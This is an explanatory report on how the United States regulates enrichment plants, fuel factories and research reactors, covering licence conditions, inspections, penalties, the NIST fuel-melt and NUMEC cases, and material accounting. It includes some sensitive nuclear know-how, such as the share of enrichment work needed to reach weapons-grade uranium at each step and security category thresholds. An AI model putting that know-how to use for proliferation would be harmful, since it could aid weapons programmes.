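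The other disputes ended in agreement. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article by the physicist Hans Bethe at the AEC's request and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. The centrifuge companies stopped work when asked, and the owners of SILEX did not contest the decision. USEC needed the government's cooperation to use the process in the United States, so it had good reason to accept secrecy. The government would find it much harder to impose secrecy on an inventor who wanted to publish and needed nothing from it.

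The 1998 regulation offers such an inventor some protection, but it is hard to reconcile with the Act. Under the regulation, private information becomes classified when the Secretary or deputy signs a decision, even though the Act treats it as secret all along. The regulation also provides that officials should not classify information when there is significant doubt about the need, and Quist questions whether the Act allows them that choice.

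### What secrecy achieved

The best evidence that secrecy could slow other countries down comes from Union Carbide's revised estimates of 1964. The company thought a highly industrial country would need eight years to build a centrifuge plant on its own, or five if it had some technical knowledge of American progress. A moderately industrial country would need about nine years, or seven with that knowledge. If those forecasts were right, keeping American work secret would delay these countries by two or three years. The least industrial countries could not build a plant without foreign advisers and equipment.

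The secrets got out in the mid-1970s, when the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from Urenco in the Netherlands. Within a few years Pakistan had set up a secret enrichment plant, and Khan's network later supplied Iran and North Korea. Secrecy and export controls had still made centrifuges harder to get. Brazil had been able to buy German machines in the 1950s, while Khan had to steal designs and then obtain the equipment through secret purchasing networks. It is impossible to tell how much of the delay came from secrecy and how much from export controls.

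The government may also have been protecting the wrong information. A government that wants only a few bombs can use machines too inefficient for a commercial plant, as the British had pointed out in 1960. R. Scott Kemp, a historian of the centrifuge whom Burr cites, argues that Iran might have done better with simpler Soviet-type machines than with the advanced designs it got from Khan. Others think Khan gave Iran a head start. If Kemp is right, some of the most closely guarded designs were of limited use to a bomb programme.

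Secrecy did not stop centrifuge development among America's allies either. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands kept their designs secret but let the work continue, whereas the AEC had asked four American companies to stop. The three countries combined their programmes in Urenco, which owns the Eunice plant.

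## Licence conditions and stops before operation

A licence for a large nuclear plant can be as short as seven or eight pages because it makes the much longer application binding. On 13 February 2026, TRISO-X, a subsidiary of the reactor developer X-energy, got a licence for a factory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that will turn HALEU into coated fuel particles. The NRC's *Materials License* for the factory requires the company to follow the "statements, representations, and conditions" in its application, so a promise made there about training or ventilation becomes a legal duty.

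### What the conditions limit

A materials licence limits how much material the holder may have at one time. For GLE's planned laser plant at Wilmington, the NRC's *Materials License* of 2012 allowed 140 million kilograms of natural and depleted uranium and 2.6 million kilograms of enriched uranium. The NRC allowed Urenco 251 million kilograms of natural and depleted uranium at Eunice. These figures do not limit the plant's output, so a plant that ships its product promptly can make far more over the years than it may hold at one time.

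The licence also caps enrichment. TRISO-X's main allowance covers uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, but the company may also hold 350 grams of uranium-235 at any enrichment for its instruments, and another 350 grams for research. At Wilmington the cap was 8 per cent, and GLE would have needed separate approval before it supplied customers with uranium enriched above 5 per cent.

Security requirements depend on both quantity and enrichment. The NRC sorts special nuclear material into three categories by how useful it would be for making a bomb. Uranium enriched to less than 10 per cent stays in Category III, the lowest, however much of it a plant holds. TRISO-X has the first commercial fuel factory licence in Category II, according to Power Magazine's *TRISO-X Secures First-Ever NRC Category II License* (2026), and must follow a security plan written for that level. The NRC let it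 use the lighter Category III rules for finished fuel held in trailers, presumably because stolen uranium would be hard to extract from the graphite balls.

Global Laser Enrichment promised in its *License Application for the Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility* (2025) that its engineering manager would have at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent and five years of related nuclear experience. It also promised a safety review committee with a chairman and at least five other members, including people from outside the operations department. Radiation protection staff would have the power to stop work they thought unsafe.

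The TRISO-X and Wilmington licences both include the conditions in section 183 of the Atomic Energy Act, which forbid the holder to transfer the licence except as the Act allows. Section 184 requires the NRC's written consent even for an indirect transfer, such as a sale of the company that holds the licence, so a foreign buyer can't avoid review by buying an American company after it gets its licence. According to the NRC, the Wilmington licence ended in 2021 as part of the sale of GLE to its current Australian and Canadian owners.

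The holder must also set aside money for clean-up, because a company that goes bankrupt, as USEC did in 2014, could otherwise leave the government to pay. Before receiving any uranium at Wilmington, GLE would have had to guarantee the full cost of dismantling the finished plant and disposing of the first year's tails. It would then have had to update the cost estimate for the plant at least every three years and the one for the tails every year.

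### Technical specifications

A research reactor's licence states its maximum power, which is 5 watts for the smaller reactor at Texas A&M and 250 kilowatts for the one at Reed College. Most other limits are in the technical specifications attached to the licence. TRTR, an association of research reactor operators, lists the industry standard for writing these specifications, ANSI/ANS-15.1, in its index *Regulatory Guidance*.

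The specifications set a safety limit to protect the barrier that keeps radioactive material inside the fuel. In TRIGA reactors, a pool type common at American universities, the limit is usually a temperature of about 1,150°C for steel-cased fuel. Instruments must shut the reactor down automatically at a much lower temperature. If the reactor exceeds the safety limit, the owner must shut it down and can't restart it without the NRC's permission. Other specifications cover which equipment must be working before the reactor may run, how often staff must test it, and how many people must be present.

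Operators must pass a written examination and an operating test, according to the NRC's *Non-Power Facilities*. Their licences last six years. A reactor operator can run the reactor alone under most routine conditions, but a senior operator has to supervise under some unusual ones.

### Who approves an experiment

The NRC does not see most experiments in advance. Owners usually group them into classes, such as irradiating small sealed rock samples, and a safety committee at the reactor reviews each class. After that, the reactor's managers can approve individual experiments in the class. The committee checks any new kind of experiment against the technical specifications and the rule on changes described below.

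One simple and common specification forbids irradiating more than 25 milligrams of explosive. The committee could approve an experiment with 10 milligrams of a new compound if it had shown that the container would survive an explosion, but the university would need a licence amendment to use 40 milligrams.

Another common specification limits how strongly a sample can affect the chain reaction. About 0.7 per cent of the neutrons in a uranium reactor emerge seconds or more after the fission that produced them, and this delay gives the control rods time to respond. In a steady reaction, an average of one neutron from each fission causes another fission. If a neutron-absorbing sample fell out of the core and that average jumped above about 1.007, the reaction could grow without the delayed neutrons. Engineers call a change of that size one dollar, and owners usually have to keep the effect of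 any movable sample below it.

### Changes the owner can make alone

The rule on changes, 10 CFR 50.59, lets an owner modify a reactor, or run a test that its safety report does not describe, without asking the NRC. The owner needs an amendment if the change would alter the technical specifications. It also needs one if the change would do any of the following:

- raise by more than a minimal amount the frequency of an accident in the safety report, or the chance that safety equipment malfunctions
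- raise by more than a minimal amount the harm from such an accident or malfunction
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- depart from a method of calculation that the safety report used to set the design's limits

The rule gives no number for "minimal". The owner judges each change, keeps a written explanation and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. Research reactor owners request few amendments, so they probably make most of their changes under this rule.

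A licensee can replace a worn pump with an identical one without a licence amendment. It is harder to judge whether replacing old instruments with software requires one, because a single programming error could disable several instruments at once, and the safety report may not cover that. Purdue University obtained an amendment in 2019 before it ran its small reactor with an all-digital control system.

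Fuel and enrichment plants have a similar rule, 10 CFR 70.72. A company needs approval for a change that would use technology it has no experience with or make a new type of serious accident possible. It also needs approval to remove a required safety control without an equivalent replacement, or to alter one that is the only protection against a serious accident.

TRISO-X's licence also lets the company revise its application if it judges that the revision does not degrade safety or weaken the design and meets several other tests. The company must record its technical reasons and send the NRC the revised chapters within 30 days after the end of the calendar year, so the NRC might not learn of a change made in early January until almost thirteen months later. At Wilmington, the NRC wanted a report within three months.

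### Hold points

A hold point is a stage that the licensee may not pass until the NRC has checked or approved something. Section 193 creates one for every enrichment plant by requiring the NRC to inspect the plant's construction before start-up. The U.S. Code requires the NRC to publish the result, but the inspection doesn't reopen the decision to license the plant.

The NRC applied the stop to each module of the Wilmington plant separately. GLE would have had to give 60 days' notice before putting uranium hexafluoride into a module, then wait for the NRC to inspect the construction and check that the company was ready to operate safely.

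Section 193 does not cover TRISO-X's factory because the factory will not enrich uranium, so the NRC wrote the stop into the licence. The company must give 90 days' notice before bringing uranium into any module of its process buildings, and must then wait for written notice that the NRC has completed an "operational readiness review". Inspectors will check whether TRISO-X has kept the promises in its application and built the factory to the approved design. They will also confirm that the staff are trained and qualified, according to World Nuclear News' *US regulator issues licence for TRISO-X fuel facility*.

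The readiness review allowed the NRC to grant the licence before TRISO-X had finished every detail. Before the review, the company must update its safety analysis to match the final design and fully define its safety controls. The NRC must also approve an amendment updating the company's financial guarantees for clean-up by then.

A hold point puts the burden of delay on the company, because the uranium stays out of the plant until the NRC acts. Once a plant is running, the NRC has to act to stop the work. But the inspectors mainly compare the plant with its licence. They can delay it over a missing valve, but they have no comparable power if they come to doubt that anyone should build such a plant. By then the owner has also spent most of the money. For GLE's Paducah plant, that would be much of the $1.76 billion cost reported by WKMS.

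### From first criticality to full power

After receiving an operating licence, the owner of a new research reactor goes through a series of smaller stops, set out in a start-up plan that NRC staff review with the licence application. Operators load fuel a few elements at a time, with a neutron source in the core, and count neutrons after each addition. The count is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − *k*), so it rises faster and faster as *k* approaches 1, the point of criticality. Operators plot the inverse of the count, which falls towards zero and is easier to extrapolate.

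Suppose the count has doubled by the time 30 elements are loaded, and doubled again by 45. The inverse of the count has fallen to a half and then a quarter of its starting value, so a straight line through the points reaches zero at 60 elements. A cautious crew would add no more than half of the remaining 15 before counting again, in case the line is not quite straight.

Once the reactor is critical at very low power, the operators measure how strongly each control rod affects it. They confirm that they could shut the reactor down even if the most effective rod stuck outside the core. They then raise the power in steps and compare temperatures and radiation levels with predictions before each increase. The owner's staff normally decide whether to continue, but the NRC can use a licence condition to require its approval at any step.

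The NRC has used this approach more formally with power reactors. Its rules allow a licence for tests at up to 5 per cent of full power before officials have approved the plans for protecting people outside the site, because a reactor at low power builds up less radioactive material. The Shoreham plant on Long Island got such a licence in 1985, while the county and state were refusing to take part in evacuation planning. It did not get a full-power licence until 1989, after its owner had agreed with the state to close it. The NRC therefore limited a finished and very expensive plant to low power for almost four years, although it might not have done so without the local opposition.

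### Going beyond the Paducah licence

GLE's licence for Paducah allows it to enrich natural uranium to 8 per cent. Fakti.bg gives the plant's capacity as up to 2,000 tonnes of uranium and 6 million SWU a year. The table shows what GLE would need for each higher range of enrichment. The last column gives the share of the work of enriching uranium to 90 per cent that is done by the top of each range, assuming natural uranium feed and 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the waste.

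| Step | What GLE would need | Work towards 90% uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Start enriching, up to 8% | NRC inspection of the finished plant | 80% |
| Hold more uranium than the licence allows | Amendment, with a new review of safety and security | No change |
| Enrich to just under 10% | Amendment, new criticality analysis and probably a readiness review | 83% |
| Enrich to just under 20% | All of this, plus Category II security once the plant holds 10 kg of uranium-235 at 10% or more | 90% |
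| Enrich to 20% or more | All of this, plus Category I security once the plant holds 5 kg of uranium-235 at that level | Up to 100% |

If a plant of this size began enriching to 12 per cent, it would almost at once reach the Category II threshold of 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount contained in 83 kilograms of that uranium. The same threshold would apply to General Matter's planned HALEU production.

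Legal approval gets harder to obtain at higher enrichment levels, even though further enrichment takes less work. Enriching natural uranium to 8 per cent takes four-fifths of the work needed to make bomb material, while going from 8 to just under 20 per cent takes only about another tenth.

Centrus has gone through the second step in the table. In February 2023, its subsidiary asked to hold more HALEU at Piketon, and the NRC's *Safety and Security Evaluation Report* assessed the request. The public version omits both the old and new possession limits.

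Urenco's enrichment increase at Eunice is an example of the third step. Its earlier licence capped enrichment at 5.5 per cent, with a hold point at 5 per cent. Staff could not enter higher settings into the plant's control system until the NRC had completed a readiness review. On 30 November 2023 the company asked to raise the limit to just under 10 per cent.

The main difficulty was criticality. Urenco had treated many pipes and vessels as safe because their size or arrangement kept *k* below 0.95 with uranium enriched up to 6 per cent. At 10 per cent, some of them no longer met that limit. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report*, Urenco analysed the accidents this made possible and made the dimensions of the affected equipment formal safety controls. It planned to modify its sample cabinets so that staff could fill them only in a checkerboard pattern, which keeps the bottles apart.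 It also changed how often staff check the balance of material in the linked centrifuges.

The NRC staff wrote a shorter environmental assessment instead of the full statement required for Urenco's first licence, and found no significant effect. The security category did not change either, which may explain why Urenco asked for an enrichment limit slightly below 10 per cent. The request left out the systems for recycling material and cleaning equipment. Urenco applied separately to use those in August 2024, and in the meantime it had to keep parts exposed to the more enriched uranium apart from the rest.

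The NRC approved the main request in December 2024 but did not let Urenco use the new limit until 30 September 2025, after a readiness review, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Urenco USA gets OK to enrich uranium up to 10 percent* (2025). The process took 22 months, five months longer than the NRC took to license GLE's Paducah plant after receiving its main application. The 22 months include time Urenco spent on its own preparations, so they don't measure the NRC's speed alone.

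### Where the conditions fail

Conditions work best when the licensee has little room to interpret them. An inspector can measure whether uranium is enriched above 8 per cent, or ask to see the written notice from a readiness review. GLE had told the NRC that none of its safety controls used digital devices, and a condition of the Wilmington licence required it to get approval before introducing any, whether or not it thought the device mattered.

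Under the rules on changes, the company decides whether a change needs a licence amendment. It has a reason to conclude that none is needed, since an amendment costs money and may delay the work. The judgement can be difficult even for an honest company. When Urenco estimated how often some of the new accidents might start, it had no specific failure data and relied on experience from similar plants and from 14 years at Eunice. The NRC staff questioned the estimates and then accepted them. If Urenco had been able to make the change without NRC approval, nobody outside the company would have had to examine those estimates first.

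The best-known failure involved a power plant, but it came under the same rule that research reactors use. In 2010 and 2011, Southern California Edison installed new steam generators at its San Onofre plant, with more tubes than the old ones and a different internal structure. Edison got amendments to some technical specifications but decided the rest of the redesign needed no amendment. In January 2012 a tube leaked, and inspections found unexpected wear in many others. Edison closed the plant permanently in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later found that in 2009 the agency's inspectors had missed weaknesses in Edison's reasoning. A full review might also have missed the fault, because the manufacturer's computer model had underestimated how fast steam would flow past the tubes.

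The rule also depends on an accurate safety report, because the owner has to compare each change with what the report describes. If the report is inaccurate, as some were that the NRC received at licence renewals, an owner could follow the rule carefully and still misjudge a change. The new five-yearly updates should reduce this problem.

Outsiders can't always check the limits either. The NRC withholds Urenco's limit for enriched uranium and the main quantity that TRISO-X may possess. The agency has a good reason, since the figures could help a thief, but people living near a plant can't tell whether it is close to its limit or how much an amendment would add.

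The NRC could ask TRISO-X to report its changes within three months, as it asked GLE to do at Wilmington, so that inspectors could question a bad decision before the company had relied on it for a year. This would be more sensible than requiring approval for every change. Under that rule, the owner of a small university reactor might put off useful repairs, and the NRC would spend much of its time reviewing replacement pumps.

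## Inspection and penalties

Section 161 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC inspect licensed work and require licensees to keep records and submit reports. Under the NRC's rules, licensees must let inspectors examine their buildings, records, nuclear material and work, even if the inspectors don't suspect a violation.

### From the visit to the report

An inspector plans each visit to a research reactor based on past inspections and agrees on a date with the owner, so the owner usually knows when to expect it. The inspector first meets the managers, then works through written procedures on subjects such as fuel handling, experiments, radiation protection and emergency planning.

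Each procedure lists things to verify. The inspector can verify them by watching the work, interviewing staff or reading records, although NRC policy since 2004 has emphasised watching. The inspector gives the managers the preliminary findings at an exit meeting, and the NRC later publishes a report. If something needs more information or a promised repair, the inspector opens a "follow-up item" to check on a later visit.

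After a serious event, the NRC sends a special team. If the team finds apparent violations that could lead to a fine, the owner can choose either a conference, which is normally open to the public, or mediation.

### Hours and resident inspectors

The NRC inspects research reactors of 2 megawatts or more every year and smaller ones every two years. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Special Inquiry into the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight* (2023), the planned inspection time for a large reactor is about 80 hours a year, in two week-long visits, and the inspector has at least 82 items to verify. A small reactor is allotted 60 hours every two years for 57 items. These hours exclude preparation and report writing.

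Between 2016 and 2020, the NRC had an average of four qualified inspectors for all 30 operating research reactors. Each inspector was responsible for six to 13 sites and also did the security inspections. A reactor that has shut down but is not yet being dismantled gets a shorter inspection every three years, according to the NRC.

Enrichment plants get more attention than research reactors. Inspectors visit the enrichment plant in Eunice several times a year, with different specialists checking areas such as operations, criticality safety and fire protection. But neither Eunice nor any research reactor has a resident inspector, who would work at the site every day. The NRC normally stations resident inspectors only at power plants and at two fuel factories that handle weapons-grade uranium, in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Erwin, Tennessee, though it also had them at the old gaseous diffusion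 plants.

### What inspectors take on trust

Inspectors spend so few hours on site that they learn most of what they know from the licensee's own records. Licensees must also report accidents and certain violations, and the NRC can revoke a licence over a material false statement. Employees can go directly to the NRC, whose inspectors follow up on their allegations, according to the NRC's *Research and Test Reactors* (2020).

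The University of Texas at Austin reported itself in November 2022 for running its reactor for nine months with two fuel elements cased in aluminium, although its licence allowed only steel casings. Aluminium casings need a lower temperature limit. The fuel was undamaged, but TRTR's *Inspection Report Archive* records a Level III violation, on a scale from I (most serious) to IV.

NRC inspectors had not watched anyone handle fuel at that reactor in the previous five years, even though the agency uses it to train its staff. The university had asked in 2008 and 2010 for permission to use aluminium-cased fuel. The NRC never began to review either request, and the university withdrew both.

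### From a letter to prison

The table lists the sanctions roughly in order of force.

| Sanction | Effect | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of violation | The licensee must normally explain what went wrong and how it will fix it | NRC |
| Civil penalty | A fine | NRC, but the Justice Department must sue if the licensee won't pay |
| Order | Changes the licence, or requires someone to do or stop something | NRC |
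| Suspension | Stops some or all of the licensed work for a time | NRC |
| Revocation | Ends the licence | NRC |
| Injunction | A court order, backed by punishment for contempt | Federal court |
| Criminal prosecution | A fine or prison for a wilful violation | Justice Department and a court |

The NRC often records the least serious violations without sending a notice. The Act sets the maximum fine at $100,000 per violation per day, which the NRC has raised to more than $300,000 for inflation. A licensee can ask for a hearing on an order, but the NRC can make the order take effect immediately if safety requires it or if the violation was wilful.

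Someone who wilfully runs a reactor without a licence can go to prison for up to ten years, or for life if they meant to harm the United States or help a foreign country. The same penalties apply to holding special nuclear material without a licence.

### Why the AEC wanted to fine people

Until 1969 the AEC could not impose fines. It could order a licensee to stop an activity, change, suspend or revoke the licence, or ask a court for an injunction. That September its general counsel, Joseph Hennessey, asked Congress for the power to impose fines as a middle option. He said that a reprimand or a cease-and-desist order did little to deter future violations, whereas closing a factory would put "a couple hundred people out of work" and leave customers without the product. All six major federal regulators could already impose fines.

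*AEC Omnibus Legislation 1969* (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1969), a transcript, includes the case of a company in Georgia that applied for a licence to run a "nuclear laundry" and opened before the AEC had approved the application. The AEC found out only because a competitor complained. It ordered the company to stop, and later gave it the licence.

The AEC's bill would not have covered that company, because it allowed fines only for licensees. A rival bill by Senator John Pastore also covered people who should have had a licence but didn't. Hennessey said the Justice Department worried that fining such people might interfere with prosecuting them, but conceded that the wider power would not create "any great problem". Congress passed the law in December with the wider coverage.

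In 1968 the AEC made 2,016 inspections of companies and institutions that held nuclear material, which led to 40 formal notices of violation and two orders. Regional offices dealt with most violations themselves, so the 40 notices do not show how many violations inspectors found.

The committee also asked what happened to privately owned nuclear material when its owner lost the licence. An AEC official said the agency would order the owner to transfer the material to someone with a licence, and inspectors would return to check.

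### Melted fuel at NIST

The largest research reactor under NRC licence belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency within the Department of Commerce. The 20-megawatt reactor is in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and about 3,000 researchers use it each year.

On 4 January 2021 operators rearranged the fuel during a shutdown. The core has 30 fuel elements, each held in place by a latch that operators turn from above with a long tool. They could not see whether a latch had closed, so they had to check with the tools.

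The NRC's *Special Inspection Report No. 05000184/2022201* (2022) reconstructs the work, which was recorded on video. Operators latched element S-1175 correctly, then probably knocked the latch loose while checking the element's height. The height gauge was too coarse to show the difference. That evening, two operators from another shift were supposed to check every latch by turning it in the locking direction. One had never done the check or been trained in it, and the other had done it only once, more than two years earlier. They worked without the written procedure, turned the tool the wrong way and bypassed a clutch meant to prevent that.

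Over the next month, operators repeatedly started and stopped the cooling pumps to keep water in a cooling tower from freezing, and the loose element moved out of position. On the morning of 3 February they started the reactor. At about 17 megawatts the power suddenly fell to about 10, although nobody had touched the controls. The tilted element was getting too little cooling water and had partly melted. Ninety seconds later, radioactive gas in the exhaust stack triggered an automatic shutdown.

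Six workers had radioactive material on them and went home that day after decontamination. The dose at the edge of the reactor's emergency planning area, 400 metres away, was below 0.5 millirem, compared with a legal limit of 100 millirem a year for the public. NIST called the NRC about half an hour after the shutdown. On 2 March, NIST reported that the fuel had exceeded its safety limit of 450°C, so the reactor could not restart without the NRC's permission.

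### What the special team found

The team arrived on 9 February 2021. Its final report, issued 13 months later, listed seven apparent violations. Two concerned the overheating and running the reactor with an element out of place. Three were for inadequate written procedures for refuelling, start-up and emergencies, and a sixth was for the failed latch check.

The seventh came under the rule that lets an owner make some changes without approval. From 2016 to 2020, NIST replaced its refuelling tools with ones of slightly different dimensions. With the new tools, the height check could no longer show whether an element was fully latched, although the technical specifications still listed it as an acceptable test. The inspectors concluded that NIST should have asked for a licence amendment.

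Operators could also have noticed the problem during start-up, because a loose element makes the power reading waver. The procedure required them to look for abnormal wavering but didn't define what counted as abnormal. NIST first told the inspectors that the reading had varied by 1 or 2 per cent, which was close to normal. After the inspectors asked more questions, NIST reanalysed the data and found swings of about 5 per cent, the same size as in an earlier case of an unlatched element.

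NIST's own investigation blamed, among other things, poor training, weak supervision and complacency. The inspectors found the investigation incomplete because it had not considered whether the repeated pump starts had helped to dislodge the element or whether the latch itself had failed, and it had left some safety culture problems unaddressed.

### The order and the restart

NIST and the NRC settled the case through mediation. On 1 August 2022 the NRC, with NIST's agreement, issued an order changing the licence. The order required NIST to have its safety culture assessed, set up a panel to monitor it, and create a better system for finding and fixing problems. In return the NRC issued no notice of violation and no fine.

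A fine would have achieved little, since it would have moved money from one part of the federal government to another. NIST's real penalty was the closure, which also penalised the researchers who needed the reactor. The NRC allowed a restart on 9 March 2023, 25 months after the accident. The NRC's *Event at the National Institute of Standards and Technology* describes three licence amendments that the agency approved before the restart. One tightened the latch checks, which operators now do with a camera. Another dealt with the small amount of debris left in the cooling system after the clean-up, and the third dealt with how NIST arranges its fuel.

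### What the yearly inspections had missed

The NRC had inspected the reactor every year before the accident and reported no problems with the way NIST moved fuel. The NRC Office of the Inspector General later reviewed the same records and found four partly latched elements in refuelling logs from 2016 to 2020, and nine unlatched ones between 1981 and 2009 in older records. In 2019 NIST's own audit committee had warned of complacency. NRC inspectors read and praised the committee's reports but did not follow up on the warnings.

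No inspector had watched a latch check in the previous five years. The refuelling procedure required operators to line up the tool with a mark on a metal plate, but the plate had no such mark. One NRC official said the procedure had seemed reasonable on paper, and that an inspector would have found the problem only by watching the work or talking to the operators.

The NRC allowed four hours a year for inspecting fuel movement at a large reactor. NIST refuelled about eight times a year and took about 12 hours each time, so an inspector who spent all four hours watching would have seen only about 4 per cent of the work. Inspectors also planned their visits mainly to meet the yearly deadline rather than to coincide with refuelling.

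The problem went beyond NIST. From 2018 to 2022, inspectors watched staff move fuel in only one of the 20 yearly inspections of the other four large reactors. The inspector general describes this as about 5 per cent of fuel movements, but the true share must be far smaller, because staff at one of them, the University of Missouri reactor, move fuel about once a week.

### Cracked fuel at a private reactor

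Aerotest Operations, a company in San Ramon, California, ran a small research reactor whose fuel kept getting stuck in the core. Inspection reports mentioned stuck fuel as early as 1980. A fuel element can stick because it has swollen or bent, so the sticking was a possible sign of damage.

In 2005 the NRC opened a follow-up item on the problem. It closed the item in 2007 because Aerotest planned to buy enough new fuel to replace the stuck elements, although the company had not yet done so. Aerotest's records for that year listed 20 stuck fuel elements and had the word "crack" beside another. The NRC's 2007 inspection report contained no significant findings.

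Aerotest voluntarily stopped the reactor in October 2010. The first four cracked fuel elements were found in late 2011, and a later inspection found damage of varying severity in 22 elements. In December 2013, more than three years after the shutdown, the NRC issued a notice of violation for running the reactor with defective fuel. The inspector responsible for the site from 2000 to 2010 had no training in damaged fuel and told the inspector general that closing the item had been a mistake.

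### Would more watching have helped?

Hennessey told Congress in 1969 that licensed reactors had run for more than 820 reactor-years without a radiation death or serious exposure. Inspectors may have kept owners careful, or small reactors may rarely go wrong anyway, and the figure doesn't show which.

Inspection failed to prevent the fuel damage at either NIST or Aerotest. At NIST, radiation detectors and ventilation filters limited the harm. The NRC was much more effective afterwards, when it could keep the reactor closed until NIST had answered its questions. It didn't have this leverage over Aerotest, which had already stopped operating its reactor.

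An inspector at an earlier NIST refuelling might not have caught the mistake of 4 January, because a more experienced crew could have done the check properly. But the inspector could have noticed the missing mark whichever crew was working. Both owners had already recorded the warning signs in documents that inspectors were entitled to read, so the NRC needed new powers less than it needed more time to read those documents and more consistent follow-up. Scheduling existing visits to coincide with refuelling would cost little, and the NRC's guidance already told inspectors to keep track of when owners planned to move fuel.

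## Accounting for nuclear material

In 1965 a private company in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for more than 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms) of highly enriched uranium. Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235, and the U.S. Department of Energy (2001) considers all of it usable in weapons.

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) started work at Apollo in 1957. The company processed uranium scrap for the AEC and supplied enriched uranium for naval reactors, according to EECAP's *Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation-Apollo Information*. Thomas (2017) reports in *Nuclear material doled out ‘like it was candy’ 50 years ago* that the missing uranium was for a nuclear rocket intended to fly to Mars.

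### Where the Apollo uranium went

Nobody disputes that the uranium was missing from the books. The dispute is about where it went.

The missing uranium may have been lost during processing. Uranium sticks to the inside of pipes, washes out in waste water and collects in filters and rags. On this account, NUMEC had been losing uranium since it opened and understating the losses on each contract. The total came to light when AEC inspectors visited while the plant held little material, so they had only a small stock to compare with the books.

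Others suspected that someone at NUMEC had sent the uranium to Israel for its secret weapons programme. The company did business with Israel, and its founder, Zalman Shapiro, had personal ties there. He denied the accusation, and prosecutors never charged him. Thomas writes that many government investigations produced no hard evidence of a diversion.

The AEC made one of the first of these investigations. *Control Over Enriched Uranium*, an April 1966 report by its Division of Nuclear Materials Management, covered NUMEC's records, stock, liquid waste, buried waste and foreign shipments. That September the chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, to examine how the AEC and NUMEC kept track of the material, which the government still owned. The office's *Report on Review of Accountability Controls Over Special Nuclear Materials*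 covered NUMEC's Apollo plant but not its plutonium plant at Leechburg.

The auditors returned to the case in 1978, in a review the government kept secret for three decades. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010), the review drew attention to the mystery without solving it. Altman, Hockert and Quinn wrote *A Safeguards Case Study of the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation* (1980) for the NRC, reviewing the plant's security requirements at the request of Congressman Morris Udall.

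Ordinary losses probably explain part of the gap, because scrap is among the hardest materials to measure. But if NUMEC understated its losses for eight years, its books can't show how much uranium went into the ground and how much, if any, left some other way. Better books might not have stopped a thief, but they would have shown the AEC that uranium was missing much earlier, while it could still check the waste and question the staff.

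### The 1967 panel

In July 1966 the AEC asked seven people from outside the government to review how it protected special nuclear material, citing the growth of the industry and the arrival of private ownership. Ralph Lumb, who ran a nuclear research centre in Buffalo, chaired the panel, which included a retired partner of the accountants Price Waterhouse. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy printed the panel's report, dated 10 March 1967, with the record of its 1969 hearing on penalties.

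The panel found that until recently the AEC had relied mainly on criminal law and price to protect nuclear material in private hands. Licensees had to pay for what they lost, so the AEC expected them to look after it. The panel thought this would stop working once a black market developed, because a high price also attracts thieves. It mentioned a recent theft of natural uranium fuel from the Bradwell reactor in England, which it understood had involved a dealer in stolen goods.

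AEC licensees did not have to meet any specific standard of physical protection, although the AEC's own contractors did. AEC staff surveyed 21 of the 39 large private processors. Nine of these had protection comparable to the contractors', and three more would have if certain employees had held security clearances.

Some plants had also stored scrap for as long as ten years without measuring it properly, and the AEC often waited a long time to hear that a shipment had arrived. The panel wanted the AEC to set a limit for each plant on how much material could be unaccounted for, and to require an investigation whenever a plant exceeded it. It also wanted the AEC to review the designs of new plants, since the layout affects how easily staff can measure the material.

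The panel said it had been assured, and believed, that there was no evidence that anyone had diverted material from American civilian programmes. This doesn't settle the NUMEC case, because the panel reviewed the AEC's policies but did not independently check how plants carried them out. It also warned that measurements at complex plants were too uncertain for accounting alone to be enough.

On 3 February 1967, before the panel had finished but after it had commented on a draft, the AEC issued a rule for licensees allowed to hold more than 5 kilograms of uranium-235, uranium-233 or plutonium. The rule required them to write down their accounting procedures and take an inventory at least once a year. In 1969 Congress raised the maximum prison term for diverting material without intent to harm the United States from five years to ten. In 1974 it extended an existing reward for information about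 illegal atomic weapons to cover special nuclear material, as the panel had suggested.

The panel also expected the AEC's regulators to eventually become independent of the people who ran its operations and research. Congress made that change in 1974.

### How a plant closes its books

The NRC's rules on accounting for nuclear material are now in 10 CFR Part 74. They work much like a shop's stock-taking, but a uranium plant can't count its stock exactly, because it has to measure a substance that changes form as it moves through the pipes.

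A plant first measures all the nuclear material it receives. Staff weigh each cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, subtract the weight of the empty cylinder, and analyse a sample. Uranium makes up about 67.6 per cent of the compound by weight, so a cylinder holding 2,000 kilograms of it contains about 1,352 kilograms of uranium. At an enrichment of 5 per cent, 67.6 kilograms of that is uranium-235. A scale that reads a tenth of a per cent too high would add about 68 grams of uranium-235 to the plant's records.

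The supplier has already measured the same cylinder, so the plant compares the two results. A fuel factory that handles low-enriched uranium must resolve any difference that exceeds both 500 grams of uranium-235 and twice the standard error of the combined measurements. The standard error measures how far a result typically differs from the true value. Staff measure outgoing shipments and waste in the same way.

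A large plant divides its site into balance areas, such as a chemical workshop and a product store, and records every transfer between them. If material is missing, the records show which area to search. Smaller areas also make a loss easier to notice, because each one handles less material than the whole plant and has less total measurement error.

At intervals the plant takes a physical inventory. Staff fix a moment after which no transfer counts, so that they neither miss a container nor count it twice. They list each container and measure whatever they have not measured before. A container that has stayed under an intact seal can keep its earlier value. They then compare the stock they have found with the stock in the books, using an equation from the eCFR's *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material*:

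inventory difference = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235. It receives 20,000 kilograms, sends out 19,960 and finds 5,028 in its closing inventory. The inventory difference is

5,000 + 20,000 − 19,960 − 5,028 = 12 kilograms.

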